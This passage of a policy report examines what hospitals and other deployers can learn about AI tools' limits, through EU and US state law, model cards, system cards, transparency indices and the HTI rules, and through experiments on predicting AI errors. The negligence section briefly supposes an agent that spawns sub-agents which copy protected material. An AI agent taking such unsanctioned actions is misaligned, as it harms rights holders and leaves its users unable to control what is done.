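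But the old article did not require a guarantee either. It required only an organisation's best efforts. The word "sufficient" was useful because it allowed a regulator to ask whether staff knew enough for their work. Under the new wording, a hospital has a good argument that it complied by offering a course, even if the nurses came away believing that the tool works on children. The recital mentions data on the compliance burden but gives no figures, and it cites no evidence about how much staff learned under the old rule.

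The loss will be smaller for high-risk systems once Article 26 applies, because the people overseeing them will then have to be competent. It is greater for the general-purpose model that drafts discharge letters, because no other article discussed here requires the hospital's staff to understand that model, and such models are harder to understand than single-purpose tools.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

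If the hospital set up a general-purpose system to rank job applicants, it would count as the system's provider under Article 25, because it would have changed the system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. It would then take on all a provider's duties, including writing the instructions for use. A party also counts as the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

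The company that supplied the original system must then cooperate closely and share the necessary information, as the 2024 text already required. The amended text specifies that this includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing and validation. The Act now lists breaches of this duty among the offences that can lead to fines.

However, the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the terms of use could be enough. The hospital would still be the new provider, but would have fewer ways to find out what it needs to know. A separate paragraph of Article 25 requires providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to have written agreements about information and technical access, which may give the hospital another way to ask for them.

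An ordinary deployer of a high-risk system is entitled to less information than a new provider. Article 13 entitles it to a description of the system's limitations and of circumstances that may cause harm, which would include many failure modes, but not to the technical documentation or to access for testing. A hospital that uses the general-purpose model for discharge letters does not make it high-risk, so Article 13 does not entitle the hospital even to instructions. It makes sense to give a new provider more, since it has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. But hospital staff who use a tool as intended also need to know how it fails, and the original provider could easily share a list of known failure modes once it had written one.

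### Negligence and foreseeable errors

A patient who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. In American civil cases, each of these has to be more than 50% likely, according to Lawfare. The standard is what a reasonable person would have foreseen, so a hospital can't defend itself by saying it never thought of testing. This is much closer to the philosophers' reasonable-expectation view than to the regress argument.

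In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, Selbst (2020) argues that AI will leave many injured people without compensation. People use AI tools to find patterns that humans can't see, so they often can't tell a brilliant recommendation from a mistaken one. Selbst's example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after making a move so strange that one expert took it for an error. A doctor who receives an equally surprising recommendation can't know whether following it will help or harm the patient, however careful she is. Negligence law holds people liable only for harm that more care could have prevented.

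Selbst makes an exception for obviously wrong recommendations, which a reasonable user would still have to reject. Cases where a system tires its users are harder. In the earlier example, five in six alarms on the general wards are false, and nurses may begin to ignore them. Courts could demand exceptional vigilance, which would discourage hospitals from using such tools, or ask only for what an average nurse can manage, which would leave more injured patients without compensation.

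One can reply, as with the responsibility gap, that a deployer who knows the error rate can foresee harm, even if nobody can say which patient the tool will miss. Selbst largely accepts this. Courts don't require a defendant to foresee exactly how harm comes about, and misdiagnosis is an expected kind of harm from a diagnostic tool. But he argues that if using the tool was reasonable, a court must hold the user liable either for every error, which amounts to liability without fault, or for none.

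This is convincing for the nurse, who sees one silent screen and has no reason to doubt it. It is less convincing for the hospital, which chose the tool, set the threshold and decided what other checks to keep. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for such choices, under which a defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss. Among 1,000 patients on the general wards, the tool misses two of the 20 who deteriorate. Suppose routine checks would catch one of those two and cost $20 per patient, or $20,000 in total. Omitting them would be careless if a missed deterioration costs more than $20,000. A hospital that does the checks has taken reasonable care and need not pay for the remaining miss, because negligence law makes it liable only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. A hospital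 can't do this calculation unless it has measured its miss rate.

The error rate helps less in proving causation. If the hospital omitted the checks and a patient died, there is only a 50% chance that the checks would have caught that patient's case, and the family must show more than 50%. Some US states allow claims for a lost chance of survival, but under the ordinary rule the family could prove that the hospital was careless and still lose. The reply doesn't resolve Selbst's broader worry that negligence law deals badly with harms that are certain in the aggregate but uncertain in each case.

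His view of foreseeability also assumes that each tool does one job. In 2020 he wrote that every AI product on the market had a limited purpose, and he expected the sort of harm to become harder to foresee if products became more general, as some now have. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) describe a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates further agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. They argue that the agent's independence can shield the user, the deployer and the developer, because none of them intended or clearly foresaw the copying. They suggest that courts should examine how the system pursued its goals, anticipated consequences and guarded against harm, and trace these features to the people whose choices produced them.

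*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) rejects the defence that harm was unforeseeable because the chain of events was new or obscure. The argument is mainly about developers, but it also applies to deployers. Whether harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how generally a court describes the event. Anyone can foresee that a scheduling agent will sometimes cancel the wrong appointment, even if nobody foresees that it will cancel one patient's scan after misreading a message. Abungu wants courts to recognise a duty of care readily and consider the detailed facts when deciding whether the defendant was careless and whether the harm was too remote. A deployer that gives an agent wide permissions would then have to show what it did to limit them.

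### State laws in the United States

Colorado passed the broadest state law on deployers in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. The original would have required reasonable care and annual impact assessments. Its replacement, SB 26-189, drops both requirements and focuses on disclosure and record-keeping, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

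Colorado's new AI law covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarises the duties. Developers must tell deployers a system's intended uses, known limitations, categories of training data and instructions for proper use. Deployers must notify people that they use such a system. After an adverse decision, deployers have 30 days to explain the decision and the system's part in it, and to tell the person how to request a meaningful human review. In discrimination cases, developers and deployers share liability according to fault, but a developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as intended. A bank that uses a tool for something the developer did not intend may therefore be solely liable.

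On paper, a Colorado deployer is entitled to be told the known limitations of a wider range of systems than the EU's high-risk list covers. But it no longer has to investigate anything itself. The old law required an annual assessment, which was the part most likely to make a bank find out how its tool performed on its own customers.

As of December 2026, Colorado's law has a firm starting date, but it is still unclear when the state will enforce it. Elon Musk's xAI challenged the original act in court, and LawFuel reports that the resulting pause in enforcement also covers the new one. The pause lasts until 14 days after the court rules on a request that xAI will make after the state issues its final rules. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement was still suspended. The attorney general published interim draft rules on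 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that the final rules would appear only shortly before the law took effect and asked for at least another twelve months. The attorney general has promised only to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

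California's rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027, and they deal more directly with what an operator knows. They apply when a business makes a significant decision without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A lender whose loan officer approves scores without understanding them must therefore give applicants notice, access to information and, in many cases, a way to opt out or appeal. The rules don't apply to a lender with a competent reviewer, which gives businesses a reason to train their reviewers but also to overstate what those reviewers understand.

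Connecticut's new duties began on 1 October 2026. One requires employers to disclose in formal layoff notices whether AI played a part. An employer can do this without knowing how well the AI works.

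## What model cards and system documents tell deployers

The EU's disclosure rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, most of what a European deployer can read about an AI system is what the developer chose to publish. The usual format is the model card. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as a one- to two-page record to accompany a released model. Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models, later adopted the format and displays each card on the model's page.

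### The nine fields of a model card

Mitchell and colleagues divided the card into nine fields. The table shows what a developer should put in each one, with invented entries for the deterioration tool.

| Field | Contents | Possible entry for the deterioration tool | Main use to the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence | Version 3, trained in 2020 | Shows how old the evidence is |
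| Intended use | Purposes, users, uses that are out of scope | Adults on general wards; not children | Capability boundary |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance | Age, beta blockers, type of blood-test kit | Context sensitivity |
| Metrics | Performance measures, thresholds and the reasons for choosing them | Sensitivity and specificity at the alarm threshold | Makes the results readable |
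| Evaluation data | The test cases and why the developer chose them | 40,000 stays in two city hospitals | Context sensitivity |
| Training data | The data the model learned from, as far as the developer can share it | Records from five hospitals, 2012–2019 | Context sensitivity |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group, and for combinations of groups | Sensitivity in women over 80 | Capability boundary |
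| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps taken to reduce them | False reassurance when no alarm sounds | Failure modes, in part |
| Caveats and recommendations | Anything else a user should know | No tests in pregnancy | Capability boundary; sometimes failure modes |

The quantitative analyses are probably the most valuable part of a model card. Mitchell and colleagues wanted separate results for each relevant group because an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 1,000 patients deteriorate and a tool designed to predict deterioration catches 900 of them. If 100 of these patients take beta blockers and the tool catches only 50 of those, its sensitivity is 50% for them and 94% for everybody else. A hospital that saw only the overall 90% would have no reason to monitor patients taking beta blockers more closely.

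Model cards have no specific field for failure modes. A developer who knows that the tool treats a doctor's order for a blood test as a sign of danger could mention it under ethical considerations or caveats, but could also complete the card without mentioning it. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, suggest that published cards may contain little about ethics because the original framework treated it as a vague concept and put it near the end.

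There is also no field for what happens after release. A developer could name blood-test kits as a factor, but someone at the hospital would still have to notice when the laboratory changed its kit.

### What published cards contain

Early audits mostly counted missing sections. Liang and colleagues examined about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face and found a section on risks and limitations in 17% of them, and in 39% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded models. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 450,000 cards from July 2024 and found that only 14% reported any risks. Of those risk sections, 96% were identical to text in an initial set of 2,672 cards, so about six cards in every thousand had a risk section that wasn't a copy of another one.

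Copying is sometimes reasonable, because many models on the site are modified versions of other models and presumably share most of their weaknesses. But the modification may have added or removed some weaknesses, and the copied text can't reflect those changes.

The main current audit, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), covers more prominent models. Its sample is the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026, all of them *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download and run them. The researchers searched each card for words connected with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk categories for generative AI. They also recorded whether the model had a licence and whether its card mentioned an acceptable-use policy, which lists the uses a developer forbids.

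Among the 500 most downloaded models on the site, researchers found a card for 498 (99.6%), an explicit licence for 425 (85%) and safety-specific fields for 376 (75.2%). Only 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable-use policy. These figures aren't comparable with the 14% that Rao and colleagues found, because their sample covered nearly everything on the site, including many hobby projects, and the two studies counted different things.

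The 75.2% is also less reassuring than it looks because, according to Chae and colleagues, safety sections often consist of general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", with no account of how anyone tested the model, which failures they saw or what conditions made it less safe.

### What keyword counts cannot show

A keyword search with a good word list can establish that a model card never mentions a subject, but it is much less useful for judging the cards that do. Suppose one card for a model that drafts discharge letters contains the sentence "This model may produce biased, toxic or harmful content," and another contains "When a patient had two drug allergies, 4% of letters left one out." A search for standard safety terms would probably find several in the first card and none in the second, but only the second would give the hospital information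 it could use.

The risk categories also match a hospital's concerns poorly. The most common in the audit was information security, which came up for 288 models, followed by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers (256) and harmful bias (183). A hospital is far more likely to harm patients through an ordinary mistake in a letter, though these priorities may be sensible for people worried about what strangers will do with a model that anyone can download for free.

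An acceptable-use policy sets out the uses a developer permits, which may include tasks the model does very badly. A deployer therefore can't use the policy to find the capability boundary, the limit of what the system does well.

How much a card contains seems to depend mainly on the company that released the model. Chae and colleagues found many safety terms in Meta's and Google's cards and few in those for Alibaba's Qwen models. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of safety terms. A hospital therefore can't assume that a widely downloaded model has a more thorough card.

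*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the most popular tenth of 66,909 Hugging Face models had longer cards than the least popular four-fifths. This and the finding by Chae and colleagues could easily both be true, because the studies measured different things. *Learning From the Best* measured length, code examples and links to other sites, while Chae and colleagues counted governance terms. Code examples help a programmer get a model running, which would make it more popular, but they don't show when it fails. *Learning From the Best* also covered a much wider range of models. All 500 models in the smaller audit are popular by any normal standard, which leaves less room for popularity to make a difference.

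Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, collected the cards of 1,000 popular models while looking for detailed examples. Of the 926 in English, only 231 had at least 1,000 words of text, not counting code. But length is a doubtful measure of a card's quality, since Mitchell and colleagues wanted cards to be short, and a developer could put the most important facts about a simple model in a few hundred words.

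Puhlfürß and colleagues checked ten model cards for 43 things that a developer ought to document, a list they compiled from 26 sets of ethical guidelines and three documentation frameworks. All ten cards described the data, the training or the tests. None explained what factors influence the model's accuracy, although Mitchell's template has a field for this, and none described any arrangement for keeping the model accurate over time. The sample was small, but it favored well-regarded cards, since five came from a group that earlier studies had singled out for praise. The results suggest that cards cover context sensitivity worst.

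Missing fields may soon be rare, because language models can fill them in. Toma and colleagues had a language model write cards for 48 models from the papers and files that the developers had published. Just over half of the cards contained no errors, and most of the others had only minor ones. The generated text differed most from the original in sections that required judgement, such as caveats and recommendations. Newer models would no doubt write better cards. But if nobody has tested a tool on patients who take beta blockers, there is no result for a language model to find, so it can only leave the field blank or make something up. An audit that counted completed fields would record the made-up answer as an improvement.

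All these audits cover public models on Hugging Face. A hospital that buys a commercial tool to predict patient deterioration will usually get the vendor's own brochure or manual, and researchers can't collect thousands of those. The percentages above don't show whether vendors' documents are better or worse than these model cards.

### Indices that score companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores large commercial developers out of 100 for what they disclose about their main models and how they build and distribute them. The average score in the 2025 edition was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, because the researchers added new indicators and scored several companies for the first time. They found that companies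 disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use the models after release, and the effects of that use.

Deployers would particularly like to know about those effects because they include failures at other organisations. If ten hospitals have complained that a model omits allergies from discharge letters, another hospital should know about the problem before buying the model.

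The 2025 AI Agent Index found even less safety information for the 30 agents it examined. The developers of 25 agents had published no results from internal safety tests, and the Index found no information about outside testing for 23. Deployers need this information most for agents, because agents' failures are the hardest to foresee.

Both indices measure disclosure rather than quality, so a company that published very poor test results in full would score well. Disclosure is arguably the more useful measure for a deployer, because a hospital, for example, can plan for a weakness it has read about.

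### Reading a system card on a hospital's behalf

For their most capable models, the leading laboratories publish system cards, which are longer reports, sometimes hundreds of pages, on a model's tests, behaviour and safeguards. Much of the space goes to dangers to society at large, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. The law encourages this emphasis. Chae and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI require developers to disclose safety risks mainly for models trained with enormous amounts of computing power, over 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations respectively.

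Suppose the hospital is considering Claude Opus 5.5 for drafting discharge letters and consults the system card that Anthropic published in September 2026. It would learn, among other things, that Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers weapons that are not novel. Governments need to know this, but it has no bearing on whether a discharge letter will be correct.

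The hospital has more mundane questions, such as how often a letter leaves out a drug the patient is taking or includes one they have stopped. It also wants to know whether the model does worse with very long records, or with records in which doctors have pasted old notes into new ones, and whether a small change to the hospital's instructions would alter the result. A laboratory could give real help with failure modes by measuring the rate of omissions on sample records and publishing it. The other answers depend on the hospital's records, its letter template and the software that passes the records to the model. The laboratory has not seen these, so the hospital would have to find those answers itself, even with an excellent system card.

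Outside testers can supply some of what a deployer needs. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, in which a model can admit that it doesn't know. The firm reports how often a model guesses on the questions it can't answer correctly, and calls this the hallucination rate. It found large differences between leading models in the autumn of 2026:

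| Model | Setting | Share of unknown answers it guessed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Not specified here | 4% |

Suppose doctors ask two models the same 1,000 factual questions, and each answers 600 correctly. The first model answers 59% of the remaining 400 wrongly, which is 236 wrong answers, and declines to answer the other 164. The second answers only 4% of them wrongly, which is 16 wrong answers, and declines to answer 384. The second model is much safer for a doctor who is too busy to check the answers.

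The rates do not rank the models overall, because models also differ in how many questions they can answer correctly. A model that guesses often could still make fewer errors than one that rarely guesses, if it can answer many more questions. The results also don't carry over directly to discharge letters, where the model can use the patient's record instead of relying on memory. Still, a hospital could act on this information about a failure mode, for instance by letting doctors use one model for questions about drug doses and forbidding another.

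### What readers do with documentation

Even an accurate model card is useless to people who can't understand it. In *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues observed that people without training in machine learning increasingly use language models at work, while the documentation is written mainly for specialists. They built cards that let readers explore the results and try the model on their own examples, and interviewed 30 people, both experts and ordinary analysts, as they worked through different versions. According to Rao and colleagues, the study also showed that developers often find existing risk sections ambiguous and unspecific. Interviews like these can show what confuses people, but they can't establish that anyone made better decisions afterwards.

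*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports an experiment that did measure people's decisions. The 225 participants spotted fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds, and some received short descriptions of how the AI performed on particular kinds of case. The descriptions could make the human and the AI more accurate together, partly because people caught more of the AI's failures and partly because they relied on it more where it was strong. This is the best evidence here that written information about a system can improve its use. But the descriptions were brief and specific to the task, and people read them just before doing it. A nurse who skimmed a model card at a training session eight months earlier may not benefit in the same way. The next section covers whether people can predict an AI's errors without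 such help.

Rao and colleagues tested a fuller document, a risk report generated for a model by their system, RiskRAG. The system retrieves relevant passages from the 2,672 original risk sections and from 649 real incidents, arranges them by use, and includes ways to reduce each risk. Sixteen developers helped design it. In a first study, 50 developers had to argue for adopting a model in a hiring system, and 74% preferred the RiskRAG report to an ordinary model card for this task. In a second study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two similar models for tasks in the media industry. With RiskRAG, they explained their choices better and decided more cautiously.

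People with a better document gave better reasons for their choices, which matters for accountability because a forum expects reasons. But someone can explain a bad choice well, and more caution is an improvement only if it is directed at the right model. The risks in a RiskRAG report also come largely from what people have written about other models, so the report can alert a hospital to a problem it should test for but can't replace the test.

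None of these three studies took place during normal work, when people use the documents under time pressure and with other things to read. The closest evidence comes from a dispute over an American regulation.

### The American rule on predictive tools

The United States has required documentation for many of the predictive tools in hospital record systems since January 2025, but the requirement will end on 28 December 2026.

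The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, runs a certification programme for electronic health records. Developers don't have to take part, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes, and 96% of hospitals had it in 2021. In January 2024, ONC issued a rule known as HTI-1 that made documentation a condition of certification. The rule required developers to give users access to 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied as part of their product, and to manage the tool's risks.

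Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the attributes as the tool's developer and funder, its purpose and intended patients, its training data, its known limitations and risks, its validation methods and results, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it. Developers also had to name out-of-scope uses. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the information had to be in plain language and available to users within the software, either on screen or through a link.

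For a hospital, this list was better than Mitchell's nine fields. It explicitly covered known risks, and it included maintenance and monitoring, which none of the ten cards that Puhlfürß and colleagues read had addressed. Even the attribute on funding was useful, because anyone relying on a tool would want to know how its vendor is paid. Nonalgorithmic gives the example of a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance, and the vendors earn part of their fee from the savings when treatment is refused.

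The duty applied to any software that learns from data and then produces a prediction, classification or recommendation. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) points out that this definition took no account of the tool's risk. But the duty bound only the developers of certified record software, so our hospital was entitled to the attributes if it got its deterioration tool from the company that made its record system, but not if it bought a similar tool from a separate company with no certified product.

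### Why the agency changed its mind

In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule called HTI-5 that would scrap the requirement, and gave its reasons in the Federal Register (2025). Developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes while caring for patients. The agency said it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at, recorded or changed one. It also had no evidence that the requirement had led any hospital to drop a poor algorithm or test one on local data. It concluded that it had been wrong to assume the information would be valuable to hospitals.

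ONC's proposal shows that nobody had published evidence that the attributes were used, which is much weaker than showing that nobody used them. The agency's source for clinicians' habits was a letter from the EHR Association, which represents the companies that had to produce the attributes and wanted the requirement removed. ONC did not report a survey of hospitals or a count of how often users opened the information, although record systems can log what users click on.

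The agency's second reason was financial. In 2024 it had predicted that hospitals able to compare tools would choose more sensitive ones, saving up to $3 billion over ten years on sepsis alone. By December 2025 it had seen no research supporting this prediction and understood that the benefits weren't appearing. But it was judging a ten-year forecast after less than twelve months. A hospital might easily take that long to form a committee, compare two sepsis tools and negotiate a contract, and a researcher would need even longer to measure the effect on patients.

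Developers also complained that the rule was unfair because it bound them but not the many other companies selling similar AI. ONC acknowledged that its powers didn't extend to those companies. This objection is stronger than the others. A hospital comparing a documented tool with an undocumented one may well hold the documented tool's known limitations against it, though the undocumented tool could have the same limitations or worse. Extending the rule to those companies could also have fixed this, but only Congress or another agency could have done that.

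Finally, ONC wanted to encourage innovation and to follow a change in presidential policy. President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order on AI, which shared the requirement's aims, and ordered a review of measures taken under it. ONC noted that it had proposed the requirement more than six months before that order.

### The final rule and the objections

The agency released the final version on 26 October 2026. It was generally milder than the proposal, according to *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026). ONC removed 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven, but kept the basic requirements for privacy and security. It did not soften its proposals on AI. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) describes the complete removal of the source attributes and of developers'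 duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents the whole package as a way to reduce burdens on developers and give hospitals more choice. The health department estimates the savings at $1.55 billion, the present value of $108.1 million a year forever at a 7% discount rate. That figure covers all the changes together, so we can't tell from it how much the source attributes cost. ONC's reasons for dropping the attributes had shifted slightly by then. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC still argued that clinicians rarely opened the documents and that the burden discouraged investment, but it added that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The EHR Association (2026) was pleased that the agency had adopted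 a number of its recommendations.

Most people who commented on the change to the attributes opposed it. Some argued that the agency was considering the wrong readers. They said the committees that choose tools, negotiate contracts and investigate accidents needed the information, while a nurse on a night shift was unlikely to study a tool's training data. The committees would read it before buying a tool, and again if something went wrong, to compare the developer's promises with what the tool had done.

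This is a good objection, since only the committee can restrict a tool or refuse to buy it. It also suggests a cheaper rule, in which ONC dropped the screens that showed the attributes to clinicians but still required developers to give each hospital the document. Building and maintaining those screens was part of the cost. ONC's argument about busy clinicians is a good reason to drop the display, but has little to do with whether a committee should be able to get the information.

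The objectors' case also has a gap. Governance committees plausibly used the attributes, but Nonalgorithmic's account of the comments includes no figures on how many did, or on tools that hospitals rejected as a result. Documentation had been compulsory for nearly two years in the record systems of almost every American hospital, yet neither side could cite a published measurement of its effect.

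Relying on the FDA for safety leaves gaps too, because many decision-support tools inside record systems fall outside its review of medical devices. For those tools, the rule against discrimination is the only federal protection left. That rule may help a hospital find out whether a tool treats groups of patients unfairly, but it isn't designed to reveal that the tool misses one deteriorating patient in ten.

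From 28 December, an American hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to ask for them. Nonalgorithmic advises writing them into the purchase contract and demanding them again with every update to the model. A large hospital group can probably insist on this. A hospital with 60 beds that buys an off-the-shelf tool has much less bargaining power and is less likely to have anyone who could test the tool if the vendor refuses.

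## Experiments on whether people can predict where an AI will fail

Staff who never open an AI tool's documentation still form beliefs about what it can do, and they use those beliefs to decide whether to trust it. Researchers call such beliefs a mental model, which *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines as a user's understanding of a system's strengths, its weaknesses and the boundaries of its errors. A deployer needs much the same knowledge, so a hospital might hope that nurses will learn on the job whatever the model card left out. Researchers can test this hope by asking people to predict which tasks a system will get right, then scoring the predictions against what it does.

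### Scoring a mental model

Asking people whether they understand a system is a poor test, because they may wrongly believe they do. Many experimenters prefer to have people make predictions with money at stake. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* describes one study in which people predicted an AI's accuracy on rounds of 12 trivia questions and earned more the closer their predictions were. In other studies, people decide whether to accept an AI's recommendation and lose money if they accept a wrong one.

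Suppose a doctor reads 100 answers from a language model. She is 90% sure of 60 of them and 50% sure of the other 40. If 36 of the 60 are right, which is 60%, her confidence in that group is 30 points too high. If 20 of the 40 are right, her confidence in that group is exact. The *expected calibration error* averages the two gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

(60/100) × |0.9 − 0.6| + (40/100) × |0.5 − 0.5| = 0.18

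People can be well calibrated without being able to tell which answers are wrong. A doctor who said "56%" about every answer would have a calibration error of zero, because 56 of the 100 are right, but she wouldn't know which ones to check. Researchers also measure *discrimination*, often with the AUROC, which developers also use to evaluate warning scores. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration is more useful to a committee deciding whether to buy a tool, and discrimination is more useful to a doctor deciding which letters to reread.

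### Errors that people can learn

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested what makes a system's errors easy for people to learn. They use the term *error boundary* for the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. This is a capability boundary within a single task.

Participants played a game set on an assembly line. An AI assistant called Marvin classified each object as defective or not, and the player could either accept this or press a button to get the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. Accepting therefore made money on average only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time, because 0.8 × 4 = 0.2 × 16. A random rule determined which objects were defective, so that players wouldn't learn to spot defects themselves. They could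 earn a high score only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

Players did learn this when the pattern was simple. In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One player first noticed the problem with small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and after about 45 rounds worked out that colour didn't matter. Players earned less when Marvin's errors followed two rules, such as red squares and small circles, than when they followed one. They also generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, which gave them more possible patterns to consider.

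Players also found it harder to learn the pattern when Marvin's errors were less consistent. Some faced a Marvin that was wrong about 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and right about all the others, and they still improved with practice. Others faced a Marvin that was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of those that didn't, and they hardly improved. The payments may partly explain the second result. For objects outside the pattern, accepting Marvin's advice earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when Marvin made no errors there, so even a player who understood the pattern gained little by using it.

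The experiment had only 25 players for each version, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying. Some of those dropped may have been trying and failing, in which case ordinary staff would learn less well than these results suggest.

Popowski et al. (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, found something similar with more complicated systems. Participants who had fully worked out what an algorithm was doing predicted its behaviour with 97.5% accuracy, but most people had trouble working it out. When the algorithm followed a compact, familiar idea and applied it much as people would, 61% of participants came close to a correct explanation. Otherwise fewer than 1% did, although many participants whose theory was partly or wholly wrong still predicted well. People seem to use a correct description easily but struggle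 to find one themselves, which is a good reason to tell staff how a tool fails instead of waiting for them to notice.

### When an update breaks what people know

An update that makes a tool more accurate can still lead to worse results, because nurses who learned the old version's weaknesses may not know the new one's. Suppose a tool assesses 100 patients and is right about 80. The 20 it gets wrong all take beta blockers. The nurses know this and correctly assess those 20 themselves, so nobody gets a wrong assessment. The provider then releases a version that is right about 90 patients, including all 20 on beta blockers, but wrong about 10 of the others. The nurses still assess the patients on beta blockers themselves and trust the tool about everyone else, so 10 patients now get a wrong assessment.

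An earlier experiment by the same group, which Bansal and colleagues summarise, found that this can happen with real players. The researchers measured an update's *backward compatibility*:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

In the example it is 70 ÷ 80, or 87.5%. A developer can raise the figure by penalising new errors during training, though this may reduce accuracy. Bansal and colleagues recommend weighing any loss of accuracy against the mistakes people will otherwise make. They also suggest that a slightly less accurate system may be better if its errors are easier to predict.

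A provider that keeps its old version and test cases can easily calculate how compatible an update is with the old version, and a hospital would find this useful before accepting the update. Neither Article 13 of the EU's AI Act nor the original model card template specifically requires it.

### The human generalization function

Marvin's players saw one task repeatedly, but a user of a general-purpose model sees it do a few tasks and has to guess how well it will do others. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make this guess, a process they define in four steps.

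1. Let *x* be a question and *f* a model, so that *f(x)* is the model's answer. The function *t(x, f(x))* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
2. An ordinary benchmark fixes the share of the test that each question makes up, *p(x)*. The model's score is Σ *p(x) · t(x, f(x))*, summed over all the questions.
3. At work, people choose what to give the model. Let *h(x|f)* be the share of its work that question *x* makes up. This depends on the model, because people give different work to different models. Its performance in use is Σ *h(x|f) · t(x, f(x))*.
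4. People choose according to what they think the model can do. Let *b(x|x′, f)* be how likely someone thinks the model is to answer *x* correctly, after seeing its answer to another question *x′*. This is the *human generalization function*. A cautious person might give the model only the questions for which it is above 90%.

A model can do badly in use because it fails many tasks or because people give it the tasks it fails. Suppose a hospital has 100 kinds of office task, and 70 of them look easy. Staff delegate those 70 and do the other 30 themselves. Model A fails 10 tasks, all of which look easy, so staff delegate all 10. Model B fails 20, but they all look hard, so staff delegate none of them.

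| | Right on the 70 that look easy | Right on the 30 that look hard | Accuracy on all 100 | Accuracy on delegated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 30 | 90% | 86% |
| Model B | 70 | 10 | 80% | 100% |

Model A scores higher on any benchmark that weights the 100 tasks equally, but the hospital gets 10 tasks wrong with Model A and none with Model B. Staff also do by hand 30 tasks that Model A would have got right. If staff knew where each model failed, they would delegate 90 tasks to A or 80 to B, and A would be the better purchase.

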